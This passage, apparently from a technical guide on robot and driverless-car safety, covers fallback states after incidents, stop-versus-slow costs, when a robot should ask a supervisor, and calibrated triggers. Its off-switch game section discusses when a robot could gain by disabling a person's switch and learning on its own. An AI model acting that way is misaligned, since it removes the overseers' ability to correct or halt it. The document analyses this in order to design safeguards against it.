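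Accounts of the delay differ. An ambulance service spokesperson quoted in The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* said the officer quickly moved the car so crews could proceed, whereas Futurism reported that the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. The head of the service said crews had reached the shooting within 57 seconds and he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient. The car still yielded in the wrong place, because halfway through a U-turn it could make room for the ambulance only by finishing the turn or backing out, whereas at the kerb it could have stayed still.

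In a similar case, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency vehicles after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). New Texas rules require operators to hold a licence and have emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), said in a letter to developers dated 8 July that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and it rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter gives no count of incidents or miles driven, so we can't tell from it how often a stopped car gets in the way.

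### The Cruise collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car harmed a pedestrian by moving after it had stopped. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the car, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, it travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph before its final stop.

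Cruise explained the error in the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, which covered 950 vehicles. The car's collision detection software had classified the impact as a side impact. The software was designed to pull the car out of traffic after a side impact, so the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise changed the software to keep a car stationary in similar situations.

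Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts because it protects the occupants and clears the lane. It was disastrous here because the car had misidentified what happened. A remote supervisor could not have been expected to catch the mistake, since moving 20 feet takes only a few seconds. After any contact that might involve a person, the car has to determine where that person is before it moves again. If it can't, it should stay where it is and get help.

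The Austin and Cruise cases rule out the two simplest policies, always stopping in place and always clearing the road. A car that never moved after stopping would have kept the Austin ambulance waiting for an officer to arrive, and clearing the road after every collision would have meant dragging the pedestrian in the Cruise case.

### Choosing a fallback state

A designer can prepare for the choice in four steps. The first is to list every state in which the robot could safely wait. For the warehouse robot, the list might include holding still with power on, holding still with power off, setting the load down, folding the arm in and parking in a side bay. Each entry should record what the state requires (working motors, a free bay, a tray) and how long it remains safe.

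The second step is to rank the states separately for each kind of situation, because a single ranking would repeat the mistakes above.

| Situation | Preferred fallback state | If the robot can't reach it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the gripper, aisle clear | Park in the side bay | Hold still close to the racking | Waiting in the middle of the aisle |
| Leaking box in the gripper, tray within reach | Set the box on the tray | Hold the box with power on | Cutting the power or driving with the box |
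| Worker within reach of the arm | Monitored standstill | Category 1 stop | Folding the arm in past the worker |
| Robot may be touching a person | Stay still and call for help | Cut the power and let people push the arm clear | Driving to the bay |
| Fire alarm, robot in an escape route | Drive to the nearest bay | Fold the arm in beside the racking | Waiting for permission to move |

Third, the robot has to check that it can reach the state from its current motion. A car at 40 mph is moving at about 18 m/s, so it covers 9 m during a reaction time of half a second. Braking gently at 3 m/s² takes another 53 m, and braking hard at 7 m/s² takes 23 m. If the car detects deep water 50 m ahead, it can stop in time only by braking hard. If it detects the water only 25 m ahead, it can't stop in time even by braking hard. Both braking distances are longer on a wet road. The modulation layer should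 repeat this check while the robot is moving, as a predictive safety filter does, and slow the robot before the last acceptable state becomes unreachable.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed" instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim measure, it restricted where and in what weather they could drive. These restrictions keep the cars out of situations they might handle badly, but only if the maps and weather data show where the floods are.

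The fourth step is to decide who or what may end each stop. A stop for a passing worker can end when the sensors show that the worker has left. A stop after possible contact with a person should end only when someone has checked what happened, and whoever checks needs a way to tell the robot it can resume.

### Restarting after a stop

Machine safety standards treat resetting an emergency stop and restarting the machine as separate steps. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to restart it with a second, deliberate action. This prevents a person from starting an arm just by resetting the button while someone else is standing behind it.

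Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over a stop that ended too early. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer who then became hidden from view. The recall was meant to improve how Waymo's cars respond to hand signals at intersections, and was one of two the company filed on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Each recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

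AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* retells the filing in more detail. On 8 May, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction seemed empty, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden by a large obstruction. AutoSpies is an enthusiast site, but its account fits both the Straits Times report and a crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA about a collision in Austin that month. That crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same crash, although it doesn't mention the recall. In it, the other driver entered the junction at an officer's direction. It records a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, and both cars needed towing.

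The car had a valid instruction to stay put, and nobody had cancelled it. A safer design stores the instruction as a hold, together with who gave it and what would release it, and keeps the hold in force when that person disappears from view. Losing sight of the officer isn't permission to go, just as a supervisor's silence isn't consent. The hold also needs another means of release, because the officer may leave without waving the car on. After a set time, the car could ask a remote supervisor to check the scene while it remains stopped.

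Waymo completed the software update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off before its signals had ended.

People at the scene sometimes need to move a robot that would otherwise stay stopped. According to Atlanta's police procedures, described in Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in Waymo robotaxis* (2026), a Waymo should pull over for flashing emergency lights, unlock its doors and lower its windows so that a company representative can talk to the officer. Officers can also call a hotline. At a San Francisco hearing on Waymo cars that stalled during a power cut, the city's emergency management director complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the fleet.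 Waymo replied, according to Futurism, that responders had asked for the ability to disengage the driving system and that the company wanted to limit its use.

An officer at the scene can see whether anyone is under the car and can move it within seconds, so removing the manual override would make blockages like the one in Austin worse. But every use takes someone away from the emergency. The override should therefore be a backup for a car that can usually move out of the way by itself, and the operator should log each use as a failure and find out why the car didn't move itself.

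### What a stop costs compared with slowing down

Stops also lose time, much of it in restarting. Suppose people walk near an arm 20 times an hour and stay for six seconds each time. The figures below assume that the arm can either continue safely at half speed or stop and then take two seconds to restart.

| Response to each visit | Working time lost per visit | Share of the hour lost |
|---|---|---|
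| Slow to half speed | 3 seconds | 1.7% |
| Stop, then resume automatically | 8 seconds | 4.4% |
| Stop, then wait a further minute for someone to reset the arm | 68 seconds | 38% |

The same figures apply to nuisance stops, which happen when a sensor reacts to a reflection or to someone who was never in danger. In this example, replacing a manual reset with a monitored standstill saves far more time than replacing a stop with half speed. Slowing down can also lose a lot of time, as the ordinary speed limit did in Parma and colleagues' simulation.

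Frequent stops also give people a reason to bypass the safeguard. In 2006, the federation of German accident insurers, HVBG, estimated from a survey that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The figure is old and doesn't cover mobile robots, but the incentive is similar. A warehouse worker who has to walk over and reset a robot 20 times an hour may cover its scanner or ask for a smaller protective zone. Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers should consider what might motivate people to bypass them, and a robot's reset log is a good place to look for such motives.

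Slowing is better when a lower speed reduces the danger and the robot can still stop in time. It doesn't help when the ground just ahead is dangerous at any speed, as it was for the car at the flooded road. If the leak from the box has spread across the aisle, a robot that drives through it at quarter speed will still carry the liquid on its wheels to the rest of the warehouse.

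## When asking is worth the interruption

Slowing down or coming to a safe stop addresses the danger from the robot's own movement, but the robot at the shelf still has to decide whether to lift the leaking box. The supervisor might recognise the liquid or have the authority to approve the lift. But asking takes up the supervisor's attention and leaves the robot waiting. A request is worth sending only if the likely benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption and delay, which a designer can work out from six numbers.

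### The cost of acting, stopping and asking

Let *p* be the probability that the lift is right, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would approve it. A wrong lift causes a loss *L*, such as the cost of clearing solvent from the aisle. Leaving a box that the robot should have lifted forgoes *G*, such as the cost of a late order. Interrupting the supervisor and waiting for the answer costs *K*. Supervisors also make mistakes. A wrong approval is a yes to an action that the supervisor should have refused, and a wrong refusal is a no to an action that should have gone ahead. Let *e* be the share of wrong actions that the supervisor approves and *f* the share of right ones that the supervisor refuses. The expected losses are:

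- acting: (1 − p)L
- stopping: pG
- asking: K + e(1 − p)L + fpG

Acting loses money only if the lift is wrong, and stopping loses money only if the lift is right. Asking always costs *K*, plus a fraction of each of those losses because the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose *L* is $1,000, *G* is $20, *K* is $5, *e* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.02.

| Probability that the lift is right | Acting | Stopping | Asking | Cheapest |
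|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $200.00 | $16.00 | $25.32 | Stop |
| 0.95 | $50.00 | $19.00 | $10.38 | Ask |
| 0.99 | $10.00 | $19.80 | $6.40 | Ask |
| 0.999 | $1.00 | $19.98 | $5.50 | Act |

The robot should ask when *p* lies between the point where asking costs the same as stopping and the point where it costs the same as acting:

(K + eL) / (eL + (1 − f)G) < p < ((1 − e)L − K) / ((1 − e)L + fG)

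With these numbers, the band runs from about 0.878 to 0.994, so the robot should ask when the chance that the lift is wrong is between 0.6% and 12%. If the chance is higher than that, the robot should leave the box where it is without asking. At 0.80, for example, one lift in five would be wrong and the supervisor would approve a tenth of those, which makes asking worse on average than leaving the box.

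If *K* rises to $15, the band shrinks to between about 0.962 and 0.983. It closes at the point where acting and stopping cost the same, which is p = L/(L + G), or about 0.980. The highest *K* at which asking can still be the best choice is:

(1 − e − f) × LG/(L + G)

That comes to about $17.25. The factor LG/(L + G) is always smaller than G, so a question is never worth more than the cost of leaving the box alone, however bad a wrong lift would be. The factor (1 − e − f) measures how well the supervisor tells right actions from wrong ones. It is zero for a supervisor who approves everything or answers by tossing a coin.

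### Slow supervisors, careless supervisors and irreversible actions

A slow supervisor raises *K*. If an interruption costs $1 and each second of waiting costs 10 cents, *K* is the $5 used above for a 40-second answer and $15 for a 140-second answer. If an answer takes longer than about 2 minutes 40 seconds, the robot should never ask about this box. The wait includes any time the request spends queued behind other robots' requests, and it costs less if the robot has something else to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled software agents that share one person and found that an agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

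The next table changes one number at a time from the original case.

| Case | Band in which asking is best | Highest *K* at which asking can be best |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.878 to 0.994 | $17.25 |
| Slow supervisor (*K* = $15) | 0.962 to 0.983 | $17.25 |
| Careless supervisor (*e* = 0.5) | 0.972 to 0.989 | $9.41 |
| Attentive supervisor (*e* = 0.01) | 0.507 to 0.995 | $19.02 |
| Irreversible damage (*L* = $10,000) | 0.986 to 0.9994 | $17.56 |

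A careless supervisor mainly raises the lowest probability of a correct lift at which the robot should ask. If the supervisor approves half of all wrong lifts, the robot should leave the box instead of asking, even when the lift has a 0.95 probability of being right. With an attentive supervisor, asking is worthwhile even when the lift is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Irreversible damage makes *L* larger, because the loss is the whole harm rather than just the cost of repair. Chen and colleagues list irreversibility among five constraints that set physical agents apart from software. In the calculation, a tenfold rise in *L* means the robot should stop rather than ask across most of the old asking band. At 0.95, asking one supervisor about the $10,000 lift costs $55.38 on average, nearly all of it from wrong approvals, while stopping costs $19.

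There are two ways to make asking worthwhile again. First, the site could require two supervisors to approve. If they err independently and each costs $5 to consult, the rate of wrong approvals falls to 0.01 and asking costs about $15.75, which is less than the cost of stopping. Their errors won't be independent if both look at the same blurred picture. Second, the robot could reduce the possible damage before asking, for example by sliding a tray under the box. That might bring *L* back to $1,000, and then one supervisor is enough.

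### The reject option and the two thresholds

Engineers first worked out a rule of this kind for machines that read characters. A machine forced to name every character will sometimes guess badly, so designers added a reject option, which lets it leave a character unclassified. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) assigns separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and derives a general relation between how often a system rejects and how often it errs.

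*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a choice between two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the machine should choose the first class when its probability is above 1 − *c*, choose the second when that probability is below *c*, and reject in between. With *c* at 0.2, it rejects between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot's formula gives the same band if the supervisor never errs and both kinds of error have a loss of 1. The robot's band is close to certainty, rather than symmetrical like Chow's, because a wrong lift has 50 times the loss of a missed one.

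Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an office program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the meeting and another for when they don't. Each option's average value is then a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the program picks the option with the highest average value. Doing nothing is best at low probabilities, asking at middle ones and acting at high ones, so the program needs only two thresholds to choose between them.

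The thresholds depend on the circumstances. The probability needed for acting is higher when someone is deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar window is worse then, and lower when they are in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on longer messages before turning to scheduling, and used this to time LookOut's offers. A warehouse robot could time its requests too, holding one for a few seconds while the supervisor finishes with another robot, if it can stay in its fallback state that long.

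LookOut asked users what they wanted, and they are the authority on that, so Horvitz didn't need a term for wrong answers. But a warehouse supervisor judging a liquid from a picture can be wrong.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information. It is the expected result of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision now. At 0.95 in the original case, the robot's best option without asking is to stop, which costs $19. If it follows the supervisor's answer, its average loss is $5.38 before counting the interruption. The answer is therefore worth $13.62, or $8.62 after subtracting the $5 cost of the interruption.

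A yes from this supervisor would raise the probability that the lift is right from 0.80 to 0.975. That is still below the 0.980 at which lifting becomes better than stopping, so the robot should leave the box whichever answer it gets, and asking has no value even if it interrupts no one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general point that a question can have positive value only if its answer changes the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Including authorisation matters for robots because a yes can grant permission without adding anything to what the robot knows.

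Many systems ask whenever their uncertainty passes a threshold, regardless of what is at stake. Suppose the robot thinks a box is equally likely to belong in either of two trays, and the wrong tray costs $2 to correct. Its uncertainty is as high as it can be for two options, but a perfect answer would save only $1 on average. For the lift, at a probability of 0.99, the uncertainty measured as entropy is less than a tenth as large, yet the answer is worth $8.60. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against confidence thresholds. Its method has language models estimate the value of each question instead. In a test that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing illnesses, worth 10, the method scored 14.14 when the penalty per question was low, against 11.49 for the best hand-tuned threshold. The language models also supplied the probabilities,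 so the results depend partly on how good those estimates were.

A robot can sometimes get the answer from a sensor instead of interrupting a person. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that had dropped an object and had to find out why. A classifier that used the arm's force readings identified the cause 99% of the time, while the best one that used camera images did so 55% of the time. They then gave six vision-language models (language models that also take images) a choice between repairing the fault, reading the force data and asking a person. When the penalty for asking was at least six times that for a correct repair, reading the force data was the best policy for four of the six models. One of the other two could not use the readings at all.

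Their rule for acting or asking has the same form as the one above, with an answerer who is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question rises to 6, the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Their robot cannot give up, so it asks even when its diagnosis is very unlikely to be right, whereas the robot at the shelf would stop.

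### An interruption cost that fades

So far *K* has been the same for every request, but a second question straight after the first is more annoying than one that comes an hour later. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built this into a robot that helps people cook. Right after a question, the interruption cost stands at its maximum, and it falls in a straight line to a minimum over a set period. The robot asks when:

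entropy of its beliefs about the goal > current cost × log(number of plausible goals)

Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of goals, so the rule amounts to asking when the uncertainty, as a share of its maximum, exceeds the current cost. Suppose the cost falls from 1 to 0.3 over five steps, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to pasta and 0.1 to each of three other dishes. Its uncertainty is 68% of the maximum. The cost is 0.72 after two steps and 0.58 after three, so the robot doesn't ask until the third step.

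In 967 simulated sessions, a robot using a small language model had the right goal at 75.2% of steps when it asked questions, compared with 57.5% when it did not. Mistakes fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per session, and the robot asked roughly two questions per session. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the physical trials involved only three people, all from the research group.

The fading penalty for asking would suit a warehouse robot, but the rest of the rule would be less suitable. It doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, which matters little for pasta sauce but a great deal for solvent. It also compares the penalty with all of the robot's uncertainty. The robot estimates how much a question would reduce that uncertainty only after deciding to ask, so it could interrupt someone with a question that hardly helps.

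### The off-switch game

All these rules assume that the robot follows the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that could bypass the person would have a reason not to. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

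Let *U* be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth zero. A person who knows *U* and chooses well allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative, so waiting for their decision keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. If the robot estimates a 95% chance that the lift is worth $20 and a 5% chance that it costs $1,000, the expected value is −$31 for acting, zero for switching off and $19 for waiting. At 99%, acting is worth $9.80 and waiting $19.80. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person chooses well, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes *U* could be either positive or negative. This is the act, ask or stop calculation with no penalty for asking and a supervisor who never errs.

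The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes surer and the person errs more. With the error rates used earlier, if a robot is 99.99% sure a lift is good, its expected loss is $0.10 if it acts and $0.41 if it asks, even if the question costs nothing, because the supervisor wrongly refuses 2% of good lifts. A robot certain of what the person wants has reason to wait only if the person never errs. The paper's example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

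For a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, the gain from waiting is:

σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of waiting for a person whose decisions track what is good for them, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. If lightning tripped the switch at random, only the second term would remain and waiting would always be the worse choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

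The original paper assumes that people's mistakes become exponentially rarer as the potential loss grows. This overestimates supervisors, because someone who approves requests without reading them will do so as often for solvent as for juice. The calculation above therefore keeps *e* the same however large *L* is.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the person is the only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding for itself.

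A modulation layer that the policy can't edit prevents the policy from bypassing the supervisor, because the layer holds the lift until the supervisor answers, regardless of the policy's confidence level. The layer's designer still has to decide which actions it should hold.

### When the estimates are wrong

Nobody knows *p* or *L* exactly. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as every robot does. Rough figures are often good enough, though. In the original case, with *p* at 0.95, asking is the cheapest option for any *L* between about $120 and $2,700, so the designer needs to know only roughly what a spill costs.

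Errors in *p* matter more near the top of the band, where the robot has to tell 99% from 99.9%. Overestimates also cost more than underestimates. If the true figure is 0.95 and the robot reports 0.999, it lifts the box at an average loss of $50, when asking would have cost $10.38. If it reports 0.80, it stops and loses $19. When in doubt, a designer should therefore lower the robot's estimate, and should base it on measured results (the next section covers how).

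Language models also can't reliably judge when a question is worth the interruption. Pathak and Krishna told six models the penalty for asking a question, which they varied from 1 to 10. For the two models they studied most closely, the best policy for a dropped object was to ask at penalties of 1 and 3 and to act at 6 and 10. One of those two asked every time at every penalty, and none of the six adjusted properly. These were fairly small open models in a simulation, so larger ones may do better. But a few lines of ordinary code in the modulation layer can do the calculation, so there is little reason to leave it to a model.

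### Permission owed whatever the loss

Suppose a sealed parcel rattles, and the robot is 99.9% sure that the customer wouldn't mind if it opened the parcel to look for damage. If the robot only weighed the trouble of asking against the small risk of being wrong, it would open the parcel. But the parcel belongs to the customer, and the robot doesn't have their permission, even if it is nearly certain they would give it.

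The law of intentional torts makes the same distinction. According to Sarathy and colleagues, actual consent makes an act no longer wrong, whereas apparent consent may excuse the act but leaves it morally wrong.

The reply is to treat permission as a requirement for acting rather than as one more factor to weigh. If an action needs consent and nobody has given it, the robot rules out acting and chooses between asking and stopping. In the original case, it then asks whenever the probability is above 0.878, however high it is. Below that, it leaves the parcel alone.

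A site can put this into practice with a fixed list of actions that always need consent, written in advance and stored where the robot's policy can't change it. A warehouse list might begin like this:

| Action | Who can give permission | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a leaking container | Staff trained to handle spills | A confident guess that the liquid is juice |
| Opening a sealed parcel | The customer, directly or by contract | A supervisor's belief that the customer wouldn't mind |
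| Moving a person's belongings | The owner | The owner's absence |
| Touching someone to guide them | That person | Silence |

The second column matters because a robot can choose a suitable question but ask the wrong person. A supervisor who approves opening a parcel can't consent for the customer unless the customer has agreed to let them.

A list has drawbacks too. For actions that are right 99.9% of the time, asking costs $5.50 and acting costs $1, so 200 such requests a day would cost the site $900 a day more than acting without permission. A long list may also make supervisors careless, which raises *e* for the requests that matter most. The list should therefore contain only actions that someone has a real claim to be asked about, with exceptions for emergencies, such as pushing a person out of the way of a falling load.

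A robot that follows a list still has to deal with probability, because it must recognise that a box is leaking before it can apply the entry for leaking boxes. If it sees a stain that has a 3% chance of being a leak, someone must already have decided whether 3% is enough for the entry to apply. That threshold should be low, since the list exists to protect people from the robot's confidence in its own judgement.

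### Harms that resist a price

Some losses have no market price, and many people object to giving them one. Suppose a designer values a crushed hand at $10 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the robot may act without asking when the chance of injury is below about one in 1.7 million. A fleet that made ten million lifts just inside that limit would crush about six hands on average. The calculation offsets the workers' injuries with the company's savings from asking fewer questions, as if both fell to the same person.

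When a robot is far from certain, the exact price *L* hardly matters. At 0.95, the robot should leave the box for any *L* above about $2,700. The exact price matters when the risk is tiny and the action is frequent, as with most of what a warehouse robot does in a day.

A better design sets fixed limits on such harms instead of weighing them against other losses. The limits on contact energy and separation distance described earlier work this way, since a robot may not exceed them however much time that would save. A supervisor's approval shouldn't override them either, because the supervisor isn't the person at risk. The modulation layer would apply these limits first and the consent list second, then compare expected losses only among the remaining actions.

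Even then, as Horvitz observed, thresholds that people set directly rest on an unstated judgement about what each outcome is worth. A site that lets its robots skip a question that costs $5 to ask, when the chance of a crushed hand is one in a million, has valued the hand at no more than $5 million. The site should work out this figure before it settles the threshold and include the people near the robot in the decision, because the figure gives them something definite to object to.

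## Setting the trigger for a request

The loss calculation shows when a request is worth sending, but it needs a probability, which the robot has to estimate from something it can measure. A trigger is the measured condition that makes the robot send a request. Engineers use four kinds, which differ mainly in what they measure and how much data they need.

| Trigger | Inputs | How it decides | Data needed | Typical failure |
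|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Speed, progress, elapsed time, object labels | Sends a request when a number crosses a limit or an action is on a list | None, or a few runs to tune the limits | Treats a harmless wait like a real blockage |
| Calibrated confidence | The model's probability for each option | Sends a request unless exactly one option passes a cutoff | Tens to hundreds of labelled situations | The cutoff stops fitting when conditions change |
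| Failure detector | Signals from inside a running policy | Raises an alarm when a failure score passes a threshold | Successful runs and usually failed ones | Misses failures on new tasks or warns too late |
| Learned help-seeking policy | Recent motion, progress, surroundings, past requests | Compares the expected results of asking and carrying on | Records of many runs with and without help | Fits only the people and places in its records |

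### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is enough to get help for a robot that would otherwise stay stuck in front of a pallet all night. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used two such rules on an exploring robot. One raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm for more than 12 seconds. The other raised an alert when the explored area hadn't grown for 10 seconds, which catches a robot that keeps moving but only retraces its path.

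Neither rule distinguishes a pallet from a crouching worker. Suppose workers block the warehouse robot 40 times a day for 20 seconds on average, with many short waits and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). With a 12-second limit, the robot would send about 22 needless requests a day. With a 60-second limit, it would send only two, but it would wait 48 seconds longer at every real blockage. Adding an input works better than adjusting the limit. For example, the robot could delay its request while the camera shows a person in the way.

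The list of actions that always need consent is also a fixed rule, which takes an object label as input. Supervisors can predict when a robot will ask under rules like these, and a new site can use them on the first day. But the robot won't ask about problems the rules don't cover, such as a hissing box when the rule only mentions leaks.

### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence scores are often wrong. If a picking model outputs 0.95 for each of 200 lifts and only 170 are right, the designer should use 0.85 in the loss calculation. Engineers call this correction calibration, and it takes a lot of data at high confidence levels. In the original case from the last section, the robot could act without asking when a lift was more than 99.4% likely to be right. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the designer would need about 500 similar lifts without a mistake, or about 3,000 if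 the figure were 99.9%.

Conformal prediction can work with fewer examples because it doesn't estimate a probability for each case. It sets one cutoff for all cases, chosen so that the right option survives in a given share of them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this approach for robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, deals with instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. It works in five steps:

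1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability of each letter. Using letters avoids a problem with whole sentences, whose probability depends on their length.
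3. Before the robot goes into use, people collect example situations and mark the right option in each. The program scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. The program sorts the *N* scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where *ε* is the allowed error.
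5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks from the survivors or halts the robot.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to decide where to put damaged boxes, and the designer has 19 examples and allows a 10% error rate. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92, the cutoff is 0.70, and an option needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be kept.

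| Option | Box with a crushed corner | Box with a damp base |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the returns bin | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Put it on the drip tray | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Leave it on the shelf | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Take it to the packing desk | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Options that survive | 1 | 2 |
| Response | Act | Ask |

The 18th score is the right one because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when we sort all 20 together. It therefore lands in one of the lowest 18 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the right option is kept. With fewer than nine examples, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so every option is kept and the robot always asks. Allowing only 1% error requires at least 99 examples.

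### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the designer might have collected. About one set in a hundred would give a cutoff that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time. With 400 examples, the number Ren and colleagues used, about one set in a hundred would keep it less than 86% of the time, and they tightened the cutoff to make up the difference from 90%. Labelling the examples took them about an hour and a half, or four hours for tasks with several steps.

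The guarantee also applies to all situations together, not specifically to those in which the robot acts without asking. Suppose the robot handles 100 boxes, asks about 80 and acts on the other 20. The right option could be missing in ten cases, all of them among those 20, so half of the robot's actions without asking could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A designer therefore can't use the 10% as the chance of a wrong lift in the loss calculation. The cutoff is also the same for solvent and juice, unless the designer calibrates a stricter one for dangerous goods.

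Ren and colleagues rely on three assumptions to get from a surviving option to a finished task: the scene description is accurate, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen option. They list all three as limitations.

Changed conditions undermine the argument about ranks. Suppose the site switches to shiny plastic wrap, and the model now gives the right option less than 0.30 in a quarter of cases. The robot then keeps the right option 75% of the time instead of 90%, and its calculation doesn't reveal the drop. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the boxes the robot handled without asking.

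The chance of an error grows with the number of decisions in a task. If the right option has a 0.9 probability of remaining among the robot's candidates at each of ten decisions, it remains at all ten only 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo already included a fix for this. Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, giving each one the score of its worst step, and applied the resulting cutoff at every step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, but the robot has to ask more often. In 50 trials with a real arm sorting toy food, the target was to complete 75% of tasks, and the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked. With this cutoff, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler method, which added options until their total probability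 passed a set level, the robot asked at 72% of steps and completed 72% of tasks.

The quality of the language model has more effect on how often the robot asks than on the guarantee. In a kitchen task, switching to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, raised the share of cases in which the robot asked from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at about 87%.

### Repairs for robots that lack the skill

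KnowNo can choose the right plan even when the robot is unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addressed this by scoring movements instead of plans. Its system, UPS, takes ten candidate movements from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator and uses a vision-language model to describe the outcomes in words. It adds "none of the above" as an option, then applies a conformal cutoff. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question, such as which hole the user wants the block in. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement.

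In a task where a real arm put a cup in a bin, people had to correct UPS for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. In a block insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted a question in words as a single step, which favours systems that ask them. UPS also depends on its predicted outcomes. If the simulator doesn't predict that wet cardboard will tear, the box will be described as landing safely on the tray.

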